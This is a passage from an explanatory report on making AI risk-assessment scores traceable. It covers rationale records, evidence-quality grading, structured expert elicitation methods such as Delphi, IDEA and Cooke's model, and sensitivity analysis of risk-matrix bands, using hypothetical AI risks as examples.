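- Four of the six severity levels treat one death as equivalent to $10 million, but level 4 pairs 40,000 deaths with $40 billion, a tenth of what that rate implies.
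- Severity level 4 starts at 12 million people out of work for a year or more, while level 5, which is supposed to be worse, starts at 15,000.
- Rolling a double six three times in a row serves as an example of a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The actual chance is 1 in 46,656.

Some of these problems are easy to fix, but every correction changes what an old score means. Each record therefore has to include the version of the scale the assessor used, especially if the workbook was still an early test version when the framework came out.

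When an assessment ends, the workbook produces a report card showing the highest risk level in each group of features, and a time-stamped copy of all finished scenarios and their reasons. The copy protects the revision history, so nobody can quietly rewrite a reason after an accident. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that the estimates may not be perfectly reproducible, and leave studies of consistency between assessors to future work. The deeper versions of the assessment take a lot of time and expertise.

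### Two Australian forms

Governments ask for much less. On the Australian Government's pilot form, the one with the 200-word rationales, officials had to rate each risk after allowing for safeguards, and explain those "planned or in place". The officer who recommended for or against a full assessment and the executive who endorsed the recommendation each added their name, position and the date. The form recorded who was responsible, but a low rating could depend on a safeguard that was only planned.

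Under the guidance for the later impact assessment tool (*Inherent risk assessment*), officials first rate the inherent risk, counting only the baseline safeguards that already exist. They then rate the residual risk, which is what remains after they add new safeguards. Comparing the two ratings shows how much an agency expects from its new safeguards. The pilot form could show this only if the official happened to explain it.

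The page also tells officials to be clear about the main factors behind each likelihood and consequence, to explain every rating, and to document "key assumptions or evidence" so that reviewers can follow the reasoning. The "or" is a weakness because an official could comply by writing down an assumption without citing any support for it. A better instruction would require both, or a statement that no evidence exists.

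If officials are uncertain or disagree, they must choose the higher rating. This is sensible for safety and saves time, but a "medium" may then mean either that an official had good evidence for it or that the official thought the risk was probably low and rounded up. Readers can tell which only from the written explanation, so each use of such a rule needs a note.

A 200-word limit may be reasonable. The invented entry for risk A is longer, but it covers two scores and includes some detail that readers don't need. A short limit discourages padding, but it does harm if officials use all the words to describe the AI system and have none left for the evidence.

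### Grading the evidence

Several methods let assessors record how good the evidence behind a score is, separately from the score itself.

Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed a notation called NUSAP in *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990), which stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. For risk A, the numeral is 5, the unit is per cent per year and the spread is 0.5 to 25. "Assessment" is an overall judgement of how reliable the figure is. "Pedigree" describes the process that produced the figure. Assessors grade it using a matrix with a column for each criterion and a written description for each grade from 0 to 4.

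The criteria vary with the subject. Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues, who applied NUSAP to environmental models in 2005, used four that also suit risk scores:

| Criterion | Grade 4 | Grade 0 | Restore failures (risk A) | Loss per event (risk A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy: does the measurement stand for the thing that matters? | Exact measure | No clear relation | 3 | 2 |
| Empirical basis | Large sample of direct measurements | Crude speculation | 3 | 1 |
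| Method | Best available practice | No discernible rigour | 3 | 2 |
| Validation | Comparison with independent measurements of the same thing | None | 0 | 0 |

The grades for risk A are invented, but they show what the matrix adds. The company has tested its restores reasonably well but has mostly guessed the loss, and nobody independent has checked either figure. A manager with money for one study can see where to spend it. Averaging the four grades would lose this information and treat the steps between grades as equal.

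Roger Flage and Terje Aven published a simpler test in 2009, which Aven and others later used to rate strength of knowledge. It has four conditions: the assumptions are reasonable, plenty of reliable data exists, experts broadly agree, and people understand the phenomenon well enough to predict it. Knowledge is strong if all the relevant conditions hold. It is weak if at least one fails badly, for example because the assumptions are gross simplifications or there is no reliable data. Anything in between is medium. Risk A's likelihood is rated weak because it depends on three events and a new version.

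The test takes a minute, but it may not separate AI risks very well. Hardly any catastrophic risk from a new model could meet all four conditions, so most entries at the top of a developer's list would be rated weak. The pedigree matrix makes finer distinctions, but it requires more judgements, which also need reasons. A company could rate every score with the simple test and use the matrix only for the few estimates that the decision to go ahead with a product depends on.

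*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) warns against reading these ratings as a mark for the assessor's work, because even a careful assessor may have little knowledge to go on when a risk is new. The rating is for the decision-maker, who may want to collect more data before going ahead. If managers treat "weak" as a failing grade, assessors will probably stop using it. The paper also recommends giving a range, such as a 25% to 50% chance that a model produces inaccurate information, instead of a single figure of 40%. A rating is still useful alongside a range, because the assessor can be wrong about the range too.

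### Replacing judgement with fixed factors

Some people would rather remove the judgement than document it. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) lists 64 factors that an organisation can observe, each concerning either likelihood or impact. They include the sensitivity of the data, the number of users, the autonomy of the system and the frequency of past security incidents. For bias, an assessor asks whether anybody has tested for it, whether the application is new and how diverse the affected population is, instead of asking how likely a biased outcome is.

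As a rule of thumb, a score starts at 1 and rises by one level for each relevant factor. A leak of sensitive data gets an impact of at least 4 if the system has many users and the data are very sensitive and very valuable. Somebody has to decide how many users count as "many". Sensitive data are often valuable because they are sensitive, and an assessor who counts the two as one factor gets a 3. For risk A, an assessor who counts the agent's autonomy and the customers' need for continuous service gets an impact of 3. A colleague who finds one more relevant factor gets a 4, which moves the risk from medium to high. The company defines its impact levels by the loss in dollars, but neither assessor has estimated that loss.

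Murphy and Matthews also suggest a formula: likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness ÷ 5), with each of the three rated from 1 to 5. Under this formula, controls rated 5 reduce even a catastrophic risk's score to zero, and controls rated 1, the worst rating, still reduce it by 20%. The formula can also count controls twice, because good controls already lower the likelihood.

The two of them still leave room for judgement. They prefer ratings by subject experts, offer the counting rule as a flexible aid and say that the framework still needs testing in real organisations. The framework's main strength is that it directs people to evidence. An outsider can verify whether a company ran a bias test, and a list of factors may help a team notice something it would otherwise have missed, as the hospital teams missed omitted doses. The factors would work well as prompts for the evidence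 field, with assessors still choosing the level by comparing the evidence with the scale.

*CORTEX* goes further towards automatic scoring. It sorts reported AI failures into 29 groups and computes a score between 0 and 1 for each group. Readers can check the published inputs, and several do not fit the stated rules.

The impact defaults are the clearest case. The designers call the starting value of 4 moderate to high severity, but they give a 3 to incidents that an outside database flags as "High Severity". Taken literally, this means that evidence of severity lowers a failure's impact score. A later passage gives a different rule, under which leaks of personal data get a 5 and interfaces that make users trust a system too much get a 3, but the results table gives those interfaces a 2. Readers can't tell from the paper which rule produced which score, or whether the 3 for severe incidents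 is a misprint.

The likelihood scores have similar problems. The designers say they assigned each of more than 1,200 incidents to a group, but the group totals add up to 624. Under the scoring rule, the top quarter of groups should score 5, which is about seven of the 29, but only three do. Three groups have 12 incidents each, but one has a likelihood score of 2 and the other two have a 1.

The weights also depend on judgement. Likelihood and impact together make up 35% of the final score. The other 65% comes from five "modifiers" that describe the setting, such as how strict the oversight is and how exposed the system is to the public. For a general-purpose chatbot, the default modifiers contribute 0.438 before anyone considers a particular failure. Two groups with a likelihood of zero still score 0.438. With these defaults, a failure with the maximum likelihood and impact scores 0.770,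 so no failure can reach the "critical" tier, which starts at 0.85.

The formula first converts likelihood × impact with a curve that flattens towards the top. A rise in the product from 5 to 10 adds 0.248 to the converted value, but a rise from 20 to 25 adds only 0.041. The curve therefore makes the worst combinations stand out less, although the designers say it makes them stand out more.

The cut-offs also affect the ratings. Six groups score 0.705, just above the 0.70 cut-off for "high". An assessor who set the oversight modifier at 0.65 instead of the default 0.75 would move all six down to "moderate", and the scheme allows either value for consumer products. The designers acknowledge that their impact scores still depend heavily on expert judgement. The weights, modifiers and cut-offs do too, so each needs its own rationale record.

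*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a company formula that scores hazards from 1 to 64, but it is unclear from the formula how a score could be as low as 1. The formula multiplies three numbers, two of which are each the sum of two components. If the minimum for every component were 1, the lowest possible score would be 4, so some components must be able to take values below 1.

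A default score can be a good idea if assessors state its purpose. In their study of AI benchmarks, McGregor and colleagues give every way a benchmark can fail a starting likelihood of 1.0, treating it as certain. The benchmark's makers can then earn a better score by adopting countermeasures. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a lower likelihood, and readers can understand the choice and disagree with it.

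### Reasons invented after the score

An assessor may make up the written reason after choosing the score. In an experiment that Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published in 2005, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice. Sometimes the experimenters secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. People missed most of these swaps and explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. If people can do this sincerely, an assessor who wants a medium band can also do it deliberately, by picking the number first and looking for a supporting memo later.

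A reader can check whether the log exists, whether it shows two deletions and whether 5% follows from the figures. No record can prove what an assessor was thinking, but traceability does not require that. A reason that the assessor thought of after setting the score may still be a good one. A more serious problem is that an assessor who works backwards from a score is likely to leave out evidence against it, and a reader cannot see what is missing.

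Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the psychological research on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that having to explain oneself often doesn't improve judgement. People who know their audience's view tend to agree with it, and people who have already committed to a position tend to defend it. Accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that has not revealed its view, cares about accuracy and wants to know how they reached their conclusion.

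An earlier experiment by Tetlock, published in 1983, shows that it matters when people learn that they will have to justify a judgement. Participants read the evidence in a criminal case and judged the defendant's guilt. The evidence they read first normally had too much influence. This effect disappeared among people who knew before reading the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict, but not among those who found out afterwards.

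A company can apply this with fairly little effort by telling assessors at the start that someone outside the team will review their reasoning, choosing a reviewer who knows the subject, and not telling assessors which band management prefers. A comment box that assessors fill in after scoring, for a manager who is waiting to launch the product, has nearly every feature that Lerner and Tetlock associate with defensive or conforming answers.

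Assessors can also write the reasons before they choose the level. Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff tested something close to this in 1980. People who listed reasons for and against each possible answer to a quiz question before choosing one were much better at judging how likely they were to be right. In a second experiment, people wrote a reason after choosing. Writing a reason against their answer made these judgements better, but writing a reason for it made no difference. This supports including the fields on neighbouring levels, since they make the assessor argue against the chosen score. A form could keep the score boxes locked until the assessor has saved the scenario, the evidence and the case for at least two levels. The time stamps would show the order of typing, but an assessor could still decide on a score before writing the reasons.

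These experiments used quiz questions and invented court cases, not risk scores for AI systems, so the size of any benefit is uncertain. Giving reasons first can also do harm. In a 1991 study by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, students who analysed why they liked various jams agreed less with expert tasters than students who just tasted them. They apparently favoured reasons that were easy to put into words. An experienced engineer could similarly drop a sound hunch because she has no document to cite. The form should let her record the hunch with its actual basis, such as "ten years of running these systems, no data", and rate the strength of knowledge as weak.

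## Recording the judgements of several assessors

If three assessors score a risk 1, 3 and 5, the average and median are both 3, just as they would be if all three had scored it 3. Recording only the 3 therefore hides the disagreement. On the hypothetical company's likelihood scale, a 1 means a chance below 0.1% and a 5 means a chance above 50%, so at most one of the three assessors can be right. The others may have misread the scenario, or one assessor may know something that the rest do not.

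The way a group averages its votes can also change the score. Votes of 1, 3 and 5 average to level 3, but the midpoints of those levels (about 0.03%, 3.2% and 71%) average about 25%, which is in level 4. For the coding agent (risk A), which has an impact score of 4, averaging the percentages instead of the levels would raise the product from 12 to 16 and the band from high to extreme.

Assessors disagree often enough that a company should plan for it. Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting, recording and combining estimates from several experts. It takes much longer than a workshop, so it makes most sense for a few risks with extreme consequences.

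### An elicitation, step by step

Suppose the company wants a better likelihood score for risk C, the risk that a model materially helps somebody carry out a catastrophic attack within a year. An organiser invites experts and records who accepted, who declined, and each expert's knowledge and employer. She sends them all the same scenario, time period and evidence, with a definition of "materially helps".

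Each expert then works alone and sends the organiser an estimate with reasons, because in an open meeting the first confident speaker can sway the others. The organiser circulates the estimates and reasons under codes instead of names, the experts discuss them, and each privately submits a revised estimate. The invented results below show only best guesses, but a real record would also include ranges.

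| Expert | Round 1 | Round 2 | Reason given in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 0.02% | 0.03% | Very few groups want mass casualties, but E4 is right that safeguards can fail. |
| E2 | 0.05% | 0.05% | Heard no new evidence. |
| E3 | 0.05% | 0.08% | Had not seen the test in which beginners got further with the model's help. |
| E4 | 0.3% | 0.3% | The others still rely too much on the safeguards. |
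| E5 | 2% | 0.6% | Had counted failed attacks, which the scenario excludes. |

E5's first estimate rested on a misunderstanding, while E4 disagrees with the group about safeguards. A reader can tell these apart only because the organiser kept the estimates from both rounds and the reasons for them. The highest estimate was 100 times the lowest in round 1 and 20 times the lowest in round 2. People also move towards a group to avoid standing out, so this narrowing does not prove that the estimates became more accurate.

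The organiser still needs a rule for combining the estimates. The median in round 2 is 0.08%, which is level 1 and leaves risk C with a score of 5 (medium). The mean is about 0.21%, which is level 2 and raises the score to 10 (high). She should therefore choose the rule before she sees any estimates, and file it with a date.

### Four procedures

The Delphi method dates from work at the RAND Corporation that Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) summarises its principles as repeated rounds, anonymised feedback and controlled interaction. The experts never have to meet, which suits large panels, but they cannot easily question one another.

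The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi method in which experts hold a discussion between two private rounds of estimates. Victoria Hemming, Mark Burgman and colleagues published a practical guide to it in 2018. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguities and share evidence, and the experts do not have to agree. For each quantity, they give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits.

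Experts choose their own confidence levels, so the analyst may have to widen some ranges to make them comparable. For example, an expert whose best guess is 3% might be 50% confident in a range of 2% to 4%. To get an 80% range, the analyst can multiply the distance on each side of the best guess by 80/50, which gives 1.4% to 4.6%. Readers also need the expert's original answer, because the expert never stated the wider range.

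In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed, the experts also begin with private judgements. A facilitator then leads them to one shared probability distribution. The experts reach it by asking what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the whole discussion. SHELF has standard forms for recording the private judgements and how the experts reached the shared distribution.

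Roger Cooke's classical model, which he set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), tests experts on questions with known answers and gives more weight to those who do well.

| Procedure | How the final estimate arises | What a reader needs in order to trace it |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Usually a median or mean of the last round | Every round, the feedback between rounds, and the rule |
| IDEA | Usually an equal-weight average of the second private round | Both rounds, notes of the discussion, and any stretching of ranges |
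| SHELF | The group agrees on a distribution | The private judgements and the facilitator's account of the discussion |
| Classical model | An average weighted by test results | The test questions, true answers, scores and weights |

SHELF is the hardest of these to check by arithmetic, because no formula produces the shared judgement from the private ones. Its record can still be good if the facilitator writes down which arguments changed people's minds.

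### Cooke's weights, and whether they help

In the classical model, experts usually answer about ten or more test questions from their own field. For each question, they give a low, a middle and a high figure. They should think the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low figure, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 5% chance of being above the high one. Over ten questions, a well-calibrated expert should average 0.5 true answers below the low figure, 4.5 between the low and middle figures, 4.5 between the middle and high figures, and 0.5 above the high figure.

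The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would by chance deviate from this pattern at least as much. An expert whose ten answers fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 scores about 0.83. An overconfident expert whose answers fall 3, 2, 2 and 3 scores about 0.002, because six of the ten true values lie outside ranges that should have contained nine of them.

An expert's weight is the product of her calibration score and her information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Even if the overconfident expert's information score is twice the other expert's, her share of the weight is below half a percent. The model may also include a minimum calibration score, below which an expert's weight is zero.

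Cooke requires that reviewers be able to examine all the data and processing tools, including the experts' names and assessments, and that competent reviewers be able to reproduce the results. This is especially important here because the procedure can give a respected specialist zero weight. A reader who sees only the weighted average cannot tell whether this happened or whether the test questions were fair.

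Researchers disagree about whether performance weights work better than equal weights. Cooke and Louis Goossens reviewed 45 studies in 2008 and found that performance weights generally did better. But they scored the weights on the same questions that had produced them, which favours performance weights. That year Robert Clemen left out one question at a time and tested the weights on the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke objected that this test is biased against his method, because leaving out a question raises the weight of whoever answered it badly.

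Later work used larger samples and held back more questions at once. In 2014, Justin Eggstaff, Thomas Mazzuchi and Shahram Sarkani found an advantage for performance weights across 62 studies, and in 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke found one in 26 of 33 newer studies. These comparisons measure success by Cooke's own calibration and information scores. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued in 2015 that the case for unequal weights was still too weak to make them the default, partly because test questions may not resemble the questions that matter.

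The later results suggest that the weights help when analysts have good test questions. This condition is hard to meet for risk C. An organiser could ask about recent benchmark results or incident counts, but nobody knows whether people who answer those questions well are also good at judging the chance of an unprecedented attack. Reporting the equal-weight result next to the weighted one takes almost no extra work and shows readers how much the result depends on the choice of weights.

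### A panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports on three Delphi rounds, held between September and November 2025, that covered 24 risks. Each expert rated the severity only of risks within their own expertise, so 34 people rated environmental harm and 163 rated lack of transparency. Of the 826 experts with trackable invitations, 163 completed the survey. Other participants nominated themselves, and the paper warns that they may be more worried about AI than experts in general.

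Each expert distributed 100 percentage points over five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic, instead of choosing one level. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses, and had equivalents for harms such as the collapse of democracy. "Severe" covered financial losses only up to $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss fit neither level. Experts may have pictured different harms for the same risk, so if two of them each put 20 points on "catastrophic", one could have meant a financial crash and the other a pandemic.

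For dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to deceive people or help design weapons, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe within five years was 21.5% if nobody added AI-specific safeguards and 12% with pragmatic safeguards. The 95% interval around the 21.5%, from 16.9% to 26.4%, describes the uncertainty of the panel's average. It shrinks as a panel grows, even if the members disagree as much as before, so a narrow interval doesn't show that they agree closely.

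A reader can estimate how much the experts disagreed from the width of the interval. If all 120 experts on this risk answered, an interval that narrow implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, which is larger than the average. Some experts must then have given figures above 50%. The researchers confirm that the panel disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe is.

Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of the panel's ratings, summaries written by a language model and other people's unattributed comments. The survey also filled in each person's earlier answers to save time. An expert may therefore have left a rating unchanged out of firm conviction or by clicking past the question. The main results do not include how far the ratings moved between rounds, although 214 people completed all three.

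The researchers tested for consensus only in a separate set of ratings, on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it. In the methods section, consensus requires 90% of ratings to fall within one point of the median and more than 60% to fall exactly on it. In the supplement, the second threshold is more than 50%, so a question with 55% of ratings on the median could reach consensus only under the supplement's definition.

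A reader of the study can trace the 21.5% to a scenario, a scale and a panel, but not to individual experts. The supplement has three to five comments for each risk, but no codes to link comments by the same person or match them to ratings. One expert did give numbers in a comment about discrimination, putting 70% on "substantial" harm and 30% on "severe", falling to 60% and 20% with safeguards. The researchers state that all data are public, but also that they report contributions only in aggregate. A complete trail would need a file that uses a code for each expert to link their ratings and comments in every round.

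### Human and simulated experts on cyber attacks

The non-profit SaferAI used the IDEA protocol to estimate how AI changes the expected damage from cyber crime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine attack scenarios. Each combines the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage per attack. The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part.

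The nine experts worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which has ten factors. They estimated the value of each factor if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular hacking task. They did this for five tasks of increasing difficulty, so each expert made 50 estimates, each with four numbers and a written reason. They then met in an online workshop and submitted a second round of estimates. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion paper on the method, the four-number format is meant to reduce overconfidence.

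The team gave all nine experts equal weight. A computer simulation repeatedly picked one expert at random and drew every factor from that person's estimates, rather than averaging the experts' answers for each factor. This avoided mixing the estimates of an expert who expected many weak attacks with those of one who expected a few devastating ones. The spread in the final result therefore includes the disagreement between experts.

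Keeping individual answers also let the team find oddities that an averaged score would have hidden. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the value without AI, apparently ignoring that baseline. Another gave the same estimate for all five tasks, although the later ones were harder. The team also checked whether people far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they arguably should. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some outliers seem to have been much more confident than others.

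For the other eight scenarios, the team used experts simulated by one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team gave it five invented professional backgrounds and asked for estimates from each. A human expert then checked the estimates for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, where both humans and simulated experts gave estimates, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the risk model multiplies the estimates together, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times larger than the language model's.

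*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants were interested in simulated experts because human experts are scarce and expensive and rarely know both AI and the area of risk. The participants recommended using a structured process like the one for humans. A company can save the prompts, model version and every answer, and a simulated expert has no career to protect. But simulated experts that run on the same model are not independent of each other. Murray and colleagues found less variation among simulated experts than among the human ones, and suggest that a lack of diversity may be one reason. Every estimate therefore needs a label showing whether it came from a person or a model.

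The method would let a reader trace a number very well, since each simulated outcome belongs to one expert with recorded ranges and reasons. The published report includes only part of this record. It has an appendix on the experts' reasons, and the team promises to release their rationales separately, but no appendix is devoted to the nine experts' individual numbers. The team advises against using its exact results for decisions for now.

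### Letting the assessed party answer

McGregor and colleagues scored 26 benchmarks as outsiders for their BenchRisk ratings, using public documents. A benchmark's makers can then supply details that outsiders could not see and help refine the scores.

A benchmark can fail if developers run it as often as they like and tune their models to it. The team gave this failure a severity of 0.8 and the usual starting likelihood of 1. Restricting access reduces the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark earns 0.56 points. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, got these points, while WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, got none.

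A reader can trace the 0.56 to a yes-or-no question about access and two published values, 0.8 and 0.7, but the paper describes no separate expert estimates behind those values. A reader who thinks that restricting access helps by only 40% can recalculate the score but cannot tell which experts would have agreed.

McGregor and colleagues expect fewer mistakes when makers score their own benchmarks, which they know best. But makers also have the most to gain from a good score, so the record should keep the outsiders' original score, the new evidence and the revised score side by side. Keeping the same record would be sensible when an AI developer responds to an external assessor's risk scores.

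### Names, codes and candour

Traceability requires knowing who made each estimate, but experts may be less honest if their names appear next to their estimates. An employee who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20% might annoy their employer, and an outside consultant might worry about future contracts. The Delphi method keeps answers anonymous partly to stop people from deferring to a famous colleague. But complete anonymity removes some of the pressure to think carefully.

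Publishing a list of participants solves only part of this problem. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the web page for the 272-expert study, names many of the experts as authors or in the acknowledgements, while others chose to stay anonymous. Readers can judge whether the panel looks qualified, but they cannot tell whether people at AI companies gave lower estimates than academics.

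Coded identities are a reasonable compromise. Each expert gets one code, such as "E4", for all questions and both rounds, and the published file shows the expert's estimates and reasons under that code. Someone outside the management chain keeps the key that links codes to names, and the organiser tells the experts before they answer who may see it and why. An auditor with the key can then trace a score to the expert who gave it. Cooke's studies have commonly used a similar arrangement, publishing the experts' names but letting only reviewers see which estimates each expert gave.

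Codes protect people less well in small panels. If E4 is the only virologist among five named experts, or writes "when I ran the laboratory", readers will know who E4 is. The organiser can remove such details and describe employers in broad groups, but even broad groups can reveal who someone is. Only nine participants in the 272-expert study reported working for a frontier AI company, so adding a region and a gender to their codes might identify some of them. In such cases the company could publish the estimates and edited reasons without personal details, and keep the complete version for auditors.

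## Testing whether the result depends on the scores

Even when a company carefully records its assessors' reasons, it still enters one likelihood score and one impact score into the matrix, and either could often have been a level higher or lower. Sensitivity analysis tests how much the band, the ranking or the decision changes when someone varies the scores, the assumptions or the scoring rules. It shows which scores the decision depends on, but not whether those scores are right.

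*Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty analysis from sensitivity analysis. Uncertainty analysis gives each uncertain input a range of values and calculates the spread of the results. Sensitivity analysis finds which inputs cause most of that spread. In risk scoring, both usually go by one name.

Changing one score by a single level can greatly affect the result. Under the car-safety standard ISO 26262, engineers score a hazard for severity, exposure and controllability, and the three scores determine how strict the development process must be. Only one of the 36 combinations leads to the strictest class, D. Lowering any one of its three scores by one level changes the class from D to C, which, according to Krisper, halves the development effort.

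### Moving each score one level

The cheapest test is to move each score up and down by one level and look up the band again. Suppose the hypothetical company leaves a product alone if its risks are medium or lower, has to add safeguards if one is high, and withdraws the product if one is extreme. Its coding agent (risk A) has a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 4. These are the nine cells within one level of that choice:

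| | Impact 3 | Impact 4 | Impact 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood 4 | 12 high | 16 extreme | 20 extreme |
| Likelihood 3 | 9 medium | 12 high | 15 extreme |
| Likelihood 2 | 6 medium | 8 medium | 10 high |

Three cells are medium, three are high and three are extreme. Changing either score alone, in either direction, changes the band. A stays high only if both scores stay the same, or if one goes up and the other goes down.

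Risk C, the catastrophic attack, has the lowest likelihood score (1) and the highest impact score (5), so its likelihood can only rise and its impact can only fall. The risk becomes high if its likelihood rises by one step, as it also did with the expert panel's mean, and low if its impact falls by one step.

A change of band does not always change the decision. If the company will introduce the agent's read-only mode in December anyway, a medium and a high rating for A may lead to the same action.

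A more serious weakness of the test is that nearly every risk fails it. In 19 of the matrix's 25 cells, changing one score by one level can change the band. If both scores can change by one level at once, the band is certain to stay the same only in the corner cells 1 × 1 and 5 × 5. A company that ran this test on its 200 risks and reported only "sensitive" or "not sensitive" would learn very little.

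Changing one score at a time can also miss the effect of changing both. A risk with a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 2 stays low if only one score rises by a level, but becomes medium if both do. In *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012) use a borrowed comparison to make this point, that nobody should test a scaffold made of several stairs by shaking one stair at a time. With two scores at three levels each, it is easy to try all nine combinations. A formula with ten inputs at three levels each has 59,049 combinations, and changing one input at a time covers only 21 of them. Researchers usually explore such formulas with a computer simulation that varies all the inputs together.

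### Giving each level a probability

The nine cells are not equally plausible, so a better test gives each of them a probability. The probability of a band is then the sum over its cells:

P(band) = Σ p(likelihood, impact), for all cells in that band

Here p(likelihood, impact) is the probability that this pair of levels is correct. Suppose the assessors give each level they chose for A a weight of 50% and the levels on either side 25% each. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the probability of a cell is the product of its two weights. The chosen cell gets 50% × 50% = 25%, each cell that differs by one level in one score gets 12.5%, and each cell that differs by one level in both gets 6.25%.

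- Medium: 6.25% + 12.5% + 12.5% = 31.25%
- High: 25% + 6.25% + 6.25% = 37.5%
- Extreme: 12.5% + 12.5% + 6.25% = 31.25%

"High" is therefore more likely to be wrong than right, although it is still the likeliest band.

The result depends heavily on the word "independent". An assessor who underestimates how much data the agent can reach will probably score both likelihood and impact too low, so the two errors move together. A vaguely worded scenario has the opposite effect. An assessor who pictures small deletions will choose a higher likelihood and a lower impact than one who pictures the loss of a whole database. The weights on each score are the same in every row of this table:

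| How the errors are related | Medium | High | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 31.25% | 37.5% | 31.25% |
| Always in the same direction | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Always in opposite directions | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Exactly one of the two scores is always wrong | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The last row is contrived, but it proves that weights of 25, 50 and 25% are compatible with any probability for "high" from 0 to 100%. An analyst who records the weights also has to record the assumed dependence and the reason for it, because otherwise an outsider cannot reproduce the result.

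The decimals in 31.25% aren't meaningful either, because they come from weights that somebody chose for being round numbers. Saltelli and colleagues warn auditors to be especially hard on such spurious precision. "About a third for each band" is a fair reading of the independent case.

The rationale record can provide better weights. For A, it gives a best estimate of 5% a year and a plausible range of 0.5% to 25%. Suppose the true chance is equally likely to be above or below 5%, and the probability on each side of 5% is spread evenly across the range on a logarithmic scale, where 1% to 2% is the same distance as 2% to 4%. The weights are then about 15% for likelihood level 2, 56.5% for level 3 and 28.5% for level 4.

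The impact score hardly needs testing. The company's scale gives each level a representative loss but no limits, so an analyst has to set them. Placing the limits at the geometric midpoints between neighbouring losses makes level 4 run from about $5.5 million to $173 million. The recorded range for A, $12 million to $45 million, is well inside it. With the impact fixed at 4, each band has the same probability as the corresponding likelihood level: 15% for medium, 56.5% for high and 28.5% for extreme. "High" is now more likely to be right than wrong, and if it is wrong, it is nearly twice as likely to understate the risk as to overstate it.

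This also affects which estimate the company should pay to study. The likelihood level changes if the yearly chance doubles, but the impact level changes only if the $25 million loss estimate is about seven times too low or more than four times too high. A manager who looked only at the pedigree grades would still investigate the loss, because its grades were much worse. Saltelli and colleagues reserve the closest scrutiny for assumptions that have both a weak pedigree and a strong effect on the result.

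Weights of 25, 50 and 25% do not fit C, because there is no likelihood level 0 and no impact level 6. An analyst can add the spare 25% to the chosen level, or drop it and scale up the rest. With independent errors, the chance of "high" is about 19% under the first convention and 22% under the second, so the record should also state which one was used. The expert panel's estimates are a better basis for the weights. In the second round, three of the five experts gave estimates in level 1 and two in level 2. If the experts are counted equally and the impact stays at 5, C has a 60% chance of being medium and a 40% chance of being high.

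### Changing the rule and the band limits

A risk's band depends on its scores, but also on the decisions to multiply them and to start "high" at 10. Moving each band limit by one point makes no difference to A, because the only products in the company's "high" band are 10 and 12. But C, the risk of a catastrophic attack, would become "low" if that band ended at 5 instead of 4, even though nobody's opinion of it had changed.

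A different combining rule can also break ties. The Australian Government's look-up table would keep A high but rate B, the chatbot that discloses personal data, as medium.

The combining rule matters most for rankings. Suppose the scores of B and C can each vary by up to a level, the errors are independent, and C's spare weight is placed on its chosen levels. C's product is then higher than B's in only about 6% of cases, so an analyst might report that B securely outranks C. But C has the larger expected loss at the midpoints of the levels. Varying the scores while keeping the same rule cannot reveal a fault in that rule.

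*Using simulation to incorporate dynamic criteria into multiple criteria decision-making* (2020) is a useful model for reporting such a test, although it is about choosing between options, not a list of risks. The paper scored each option on criteria such as cost, local jobs and customer satisfaction, and weighted the criteria. It let every score vary by 10%, repeated this 10,000 times, and then varied the weights as well. Option 2 generally stayed the best. It would lose its place only if the weight on cost exceeded the combined weight of four other criteria (local jobs, customer satisfaction and two measures of queues). Readers can judge that condition for themselves without repeating the simulation.

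The 10% would not carry over to a risk matrix, where the smallest possible change is a whole level.

### Switching assumptions

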